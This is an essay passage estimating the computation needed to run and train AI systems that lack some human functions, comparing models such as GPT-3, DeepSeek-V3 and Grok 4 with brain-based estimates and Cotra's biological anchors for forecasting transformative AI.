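Current language models are partial minds that already exist. They have no bodies of their own, they see less reliably than people, and most of them stop learning after training. A model's cost depends mainly on how many of its *parameters*, the numbers it learned in training, it uses for each *token*, a word or part of a word. Each of these parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

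FLOP/s ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

The table assumes that a model writes 50 tokens a second, about ten times as fast as a person talks.

| Model | Parameters used per token | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight, December 2024) | 37 billion | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 1.75 × 10¹³ |
| A hypothetical very large model | 1 trillion | 10¹⁴ |

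DeepSeek-V3 is much more capable than GPT-3 and has 671 billion parameters, but it takes less computing power to run because it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. Better open-weight models have come out since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally kept the sizes of their leading models secret, so the last row is an illustration rather than an estimate of any particular model. The model in that row would still use only a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

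The formula leaves out the extra computation a model does when processing a long text, and the memory it needs to hold all its parameters, including those it isn't using at the moment. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fill the memory of 28 RTX 4090s, even though a single card could in theory do the arithmetic. For this model, Cannell was right that memory is a tighter limit than FLOP/s.

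Byrnes compared GPT-3 with only the parts of the brain that do similar work. He assumed that these make up a tenth of the cortex, that the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that a thought lasts about 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the equivalent step. Cannell thought GPT-3's figure should be nearer 8 × 10¹¹ and considered the two about equal, given the uncertainty. Nobody knows whether a step in GPT-3 corresponds to a thought, but the comparison gives no sign that the brain needs thousands of times more or less computation than a computer to handle language.

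A single copy of a leading model probably uses less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If so, a good deal of reasoning needs less computing power than Carlsmith's central figure for a whole mind. A dangerous AI might need more, because current models still fall short in planning and judgement, and nobody knows whether those abilities require more computation or only better training. A model can also spend hours on a hard problem, and a developer may run many copies at once, so a finished piece of work can take a lot of computation even when each copy uses little per second.

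Once a company has paid for training, which costs far more than running the system, a mind that needs less computing power mainly lets it run more copies. A cluster that could run 10,000 whole minds could run 100,000 partial minds that each needed a tenth of the computing power. Leaving out functions may therefore have little effect on when the first dangerous system could run, but considerably increase how many copies could work at the same time.

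## What it takes to train a system that lacks some human functions

Training a system may require a function that the finished system can do without. Leaving that function out of the finished system may therefore reduce the computing power needed to run it without reducing the computing power needed to train it.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known forecast of AI based on biological anchors. She asked when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered six estimates of how much.

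The **lifetime anchor** is the computation that one brain performs while its owner grows up. The **evolution anchor** is the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the sum:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals alive at a time × 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure per animal is roughly that of a nematode worm, because tiny animals are so numerous that the rest barely affect the total.

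The three **neural-network anchors** start from the computing power needed to run a brain:

1. A brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. A machine may be ten times less efficient, so it needs 10¹⁶.
3. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, such a machine has 10¹⁵ parameters.
4. Earlier training runs suggest that training it takes about 10³⁰ × H FLOP, where H is the *effective horizon* in seconds.

The horizon is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for founding a company. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three ranges. The **genome anchor** keeps the brain's running speed but assumes a long horizon and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸.

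The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. They all assume the training methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15 or 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

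Epoch AI and Alexander disagree about which of the two horizons got 15 per cent and which got 20. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and companies would spend more, which gave a median date of 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

Many forecasters now think even 2040 looks late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mainly to Ajeya Cotra's estimate of how fast training methods would improve, which she said was the part she had researched least. She expected better methods to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but later estimates are about 3. John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a revised version of her model and got a date of 2030.

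### Where a missing function would enter

Cotra's model doesn't account for functions that a machine could lack, but one could add an allowance for them in several places, most obviously in model size. Holden Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that Cotra assumed a model ten times the size of a brain, and that a smaller one might be big enough. If a dangerous machine needed the equivalent of only a tenth of a brain, that would cancel Cotra's tenfold allowance for inefficiency, and the model would be the size of one brain.

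Making a model smaller saves proportionally more computation in training than in running, because a smaller model usually needs less training data as well as less computation for each piece of data. If the data shrinks in proportion to the model, a model half as large takes a quarter of the computation to train.

Shortening the horizon reduces the computation much more, since each step down the three ranges cuts the estimate by a factor of several hundred or more. But a system with a short horizon has never learned directly from results that take months to arrive, and planning against opposition involves many such results. Learning from delayed results is therefore one of the functions a dangerous system would need most, even though leaving it out would reduce the computation most.

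Karnofsky suggests a way around this. A model trained to write the next sentence can produce a long essay by repeating that short task. If strategy also breaks down into short tasks, developers could train a good planner cheaply. But strategy may not break down this way. Kirgis and colleagues' research agent did each small job well and still abandoned its best ideas too soon.

Cotra wrote that halving the computation needed through better methods might require progress on partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This was one reason she assumed a halving every two to three years, although the computation needed for image recognition had halved every 16 months. A developer who needed only language could ignore vision and motor control. But even a halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 1.7 times a year, so assuming that faster rate would have corrected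 just a small part of her error.

The evolution anchor is the hardest to adjust for missing functions. If only the last 2.5 million years mattered, with 100,000 of our ancestors alive at a time and each brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total would fall from 10⁴¹ to about 10³⁴ FLOP. But our ancestors already had eyes, hands and an ape's brain at the start of that period. The smaller figure is right only if a developer can supply an equally good starting point without using any compute, and nobody knows how much of the earlier evolution that starting point required.

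### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real systems. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives a total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's median of 10²⁸ FLOP is higher because she adjusted for machines being less efficient than nature. She also doubted the anchor because it implied that AI companies should already have been close to transformative AI.

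The computation used to train a language model is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Epoch AI lists the same figure, and estimates compute from benchmark scores or hardware for models whose developers publish less.

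| Model | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. It used five times as much computation as a human brain would in a lifetime, based on the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates.

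The most capable models don't necessarily take the most computation to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. These included some that had advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

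Several companies have used far more than a human lifetime's computation to train systems that still lack some human abilities, as Hong's tests on office work showed. So with present methods, that much computation is not enough to produce every ability an adult has.

With better training methods, a system may be able to learn from as little data as a person does, since every adult brain has done so. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years, a tiny fraction of the text used to train Llama 3.1, though that person also sees, moves and gets answers to questions. One explanation for the difference is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, while a network starts with random numbers. Another is that people learn more from each experience.

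The models judge their own work badly and give up on good plans, even after training with hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of computation. Training mostly on text could explain why they lag in sight and movement, but it doesn't seem to explain these other problems. This suggests that they need more of the right kind of training, or a better method, though more computation has helped so far and may help again.

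Cotra's higher anchors seem to overestimate the compute needed to train a system that has only some human cognitive functions. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and roughly a thousandth of her median for the shortest horizon. Models trained with that much compute or less already write software and do advanced mathematics, so a system can acquire many intellectual abilities with far less compute than her higher estimates for a whole mind.

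### Converting savings into years

A saving in training computation brings forward the date at which developers can afford a system. If the computation they use grows by a constant factor each year, then

years gained = log(saving) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, a system that needs a tenth as much compute could be trained 1.5 years sooner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, which reduces the gain to 1.4 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that estimate is 4 to 6 times a year, which gives a gain of between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

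| Yearly growth | Twofold saving | Tenfold saving | Thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (sales of AI computing power) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 5 times (largest training runs) | 5 months | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 10.7 times (training computation and better methods together) | 3.5 months | 1 year | 2.9 years |

The last row uses a figure that Crox took from Epoch AI's data, combining 3.6-fold growth in computation with 3-fold improvement in methods. This row is the best for estimating when AI will reach a fixed level of ability, because developers benefit from both kinds of progress at once.

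Byrnes guessed that leaving out irrelevant functions halves the compute needed. In the middle row, that would make the system arrive five months earlier, or ten if a model half the size also needs half the data. Even a system that needed only a tenth of a brain and a tenth of the data would arrive less than three years earlier. Its training compute would fall by two orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the thirteen between Cotra's lowest and highest medians.

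Growth in training compute may be slowing, which would make each saving in compute worth more time. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a developer should have finished one of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI's records showed nothing that large. Companies may be keeping their largest runs secret. Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless companies use more chips to compensate.

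Like the earlier calculations for running a system, these assume that a lack of computation causes the delay. If the cause is instead that nobody has found the necessary method, saving computation would help mainly by letting researchers test more ideas for the same money.

### What text carries

Language models can do without many human functions partly because the people who wrote their training data had them. A cook burns a sauce, smells it, feels annoyed and writes in her recipe to keep the heat low. A model trained on the recipe can learn this without being able to cook, smell or feel annoyed. Similarly, the people blind from birth in Kim, Elli and Bedny's experiment knew a good deal about what animals look like.

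Text can therefore supply functions that an ability needs for its development. The model doesn't need to see or feel, but somebody had to.

A rough calculation suggests how much human computation went into producing a language model's training data. If each of the 15.6 trillion tokens in Llama 3.1's training data took one second to write, about the speed of ordinary typing, and a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then the writers' brains performed 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP as they wrote. That is about 400 times as much as Meta used to train the model. The estimate should be lowered because some of the text is copied or machine-generated, but it also leaves out the years of experience that the writers drew on.

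A system trained without human data would have to work out for itself what that data would have taught it, or find a substitute. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So human examples can be unnecessary, or even hold a system back. But OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training took on the order of 10²³ FLOP to learn one board game. GPT-3, which was trained on human text and could write about almost anything, took only a few times as much.

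Go, like chess, is a closed problem. Self-play is harder to use for learning to run a company or breed a crop, because nobody has a good enough simulator and a real crop takes months to grow. A system that learned such things on its own would need senses or instruments, some way to act on the world, and probably the curiosity that Byrnes describes. It might also need something that functions like fear, because otherwise it could wreck its equipment before it had learned much.

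Some recent work described as training without data still depends on people. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent programming problems, solve them and learn from whether its answers worked when a computer ran them. The model got better at programming and mathematics without any human-written problems, but it started as Qwen2.5, which had already learned from trillions of tokens of text. This kind of self-training can extend abilities that a model has learned from people's writing, but the experiment doesn't show that a system could acquire them from nothing.

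People also know things they seldom write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. A system trained on text should be weakest at such skills, as current models are. Developers can therefore leave out manual skill with little effort, though adding it later would take a lot of work.

### Images, video and robots

If reasoning depended on sight, training a model on pictures should make it noticeably better at reasoning in text. Experiments so far have found modest benefits and some drawbacks.

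Models trained without pictures are the clearest evidence that a model doesn't need them. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, handles only text and scored 79.8 per cent on a demanding American school mathematics contest. Its developers started with a model that had learned from human text, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers.

Text can prepare a model to reason about pictures. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Junlin Han and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 controlled experiments, varying the text a model learned from before they connected it to an image processor. The model's ability to reason about images came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, while its ability to perceive what was in them depended more on the image processor and the visual training.

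The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested whether visual training improves a model's performance on text. As described in its report on Kimi K2.5 (2026), it took a model that already handled text and images and trained it further on visual tasks, including counting objects and reading charts. The model's score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning in text, and from 84.3 to 86.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the visual tasks were science problems, so the model may have gained more from practice at solving problems than from looking at pictures. Gains of about two points are also far too small to suggest that reasoning requires sight.

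In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Shengbang Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, captioned images and video, some of it labelled with actions. They found that visual and written data complemented each other, but that vision needed far more data than language did. A developer who adds sight therefore has to do much more training, even if sight doesn't harm the model's reasoning.

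Different kinds of data can also compete for a model's capacity. Mustafa Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on mixtures of text and images, and found that models performed considerably better when they could use different parameters for each. The network that Dobs and colleagues trained on both faces and objects similarly divided into two systems.

Robot data can do more damage. *ChatVLA* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes how training a vision-and-language model to control a robot can overwrite its ability to connect pictures with words, and how the two jobs interfere when a model learns them together. The researchers taught their model control first, then brought back pictures and text, and gave the two jobs partly separate parameters. The model scored about six times as high as an earlier robot model on a test of university-level questions with pictures, and could still carry out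 tasks with a real robot arm. The damage was evidently avoidable, but the experiment gives no evidence that learning to handle objects improved the model's thinking.

None of these studies tests whether sight or movement would help with the planning and judgement that current models lack. A model that had to deal with the results of its own actions for weeks might learn something that text and short videos can't teach, but it could get that experience either from working on software projects or from controlling a robot.

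### What biology can and cannot bound

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky called forecasting AI's arrival from biology "the trick that never works". A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts, because chips and brains obviously use energy in very different ways. He argued that they probably use computation in very different ways too, and that people overlook this only because they don't understand how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought. Without that understanding, he saw no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of computation.

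Yudkowsky's historical example was Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Moravec was close to right about how fast computers would improve, but no such AI appeared. Cotra could reply that Moravec left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought this was true, but that Moravec's deeper mistake was to assume that the brain's computing power had any bearing on what an AI would need.

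Yudkowsky also denied that steady improvement could replace new ideas. He argued that if better methods merely halved the computation needed every few years, programmers using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with perhaps 16 times as much computing power, which he thought was plainly false. Evidence from chess supports both sides. Paul Christiano calculated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, a smaller gain than came from better hardware over the same period. But no realistic amount of computing power would let the old software play at the modern level.

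Alexander argued in 2026 that Cotra's approach has held up better than Yudkowsky expected, because progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more computation. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The two positions are compatible, because smooth growth lets forecasters predict how much computation developers will have, but not how much a given ability will require.

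The best defence of the anchors is Karnofsky's argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that they can set a limit without giving a date. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, stated the reasoning in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. If developers find good methods soon after they get the computing power to use them, machines will match the brain when they have as much computation as the brain does, assuming biology uses the best possible method, or sooner if biology's method is wasteful.

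An upper limit on the computation needed to train a mind with every human ability would be especially useful for forecasting a machine that lacks some of them. That much computation would also be enough to train a mind with the dangerous abilities, so a forecaster could use the limit without knowing which functions are dispensable.

But finding good methods is a demanding condition. Several models have already exceeded the lifetime anchor without gaining every human ability, so it is not an upper limit for present methods. The evolution anchor is the safest remaining candidate, on the grounds that a developer with no better idea could search as blindly as evolution did. Jennifer Lin, in *Biological anchors external review*, doubts that a developer could do even this, because nobody knows how to define a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could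 search efficiently. Evolution also tested designs across a whole planet, and simulating one would take computation that the anchor leaves out.

Even if Lin is wrong, the limit is very loose. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If training computation grows fivefold a year, developers would need about twenty years to reach it.
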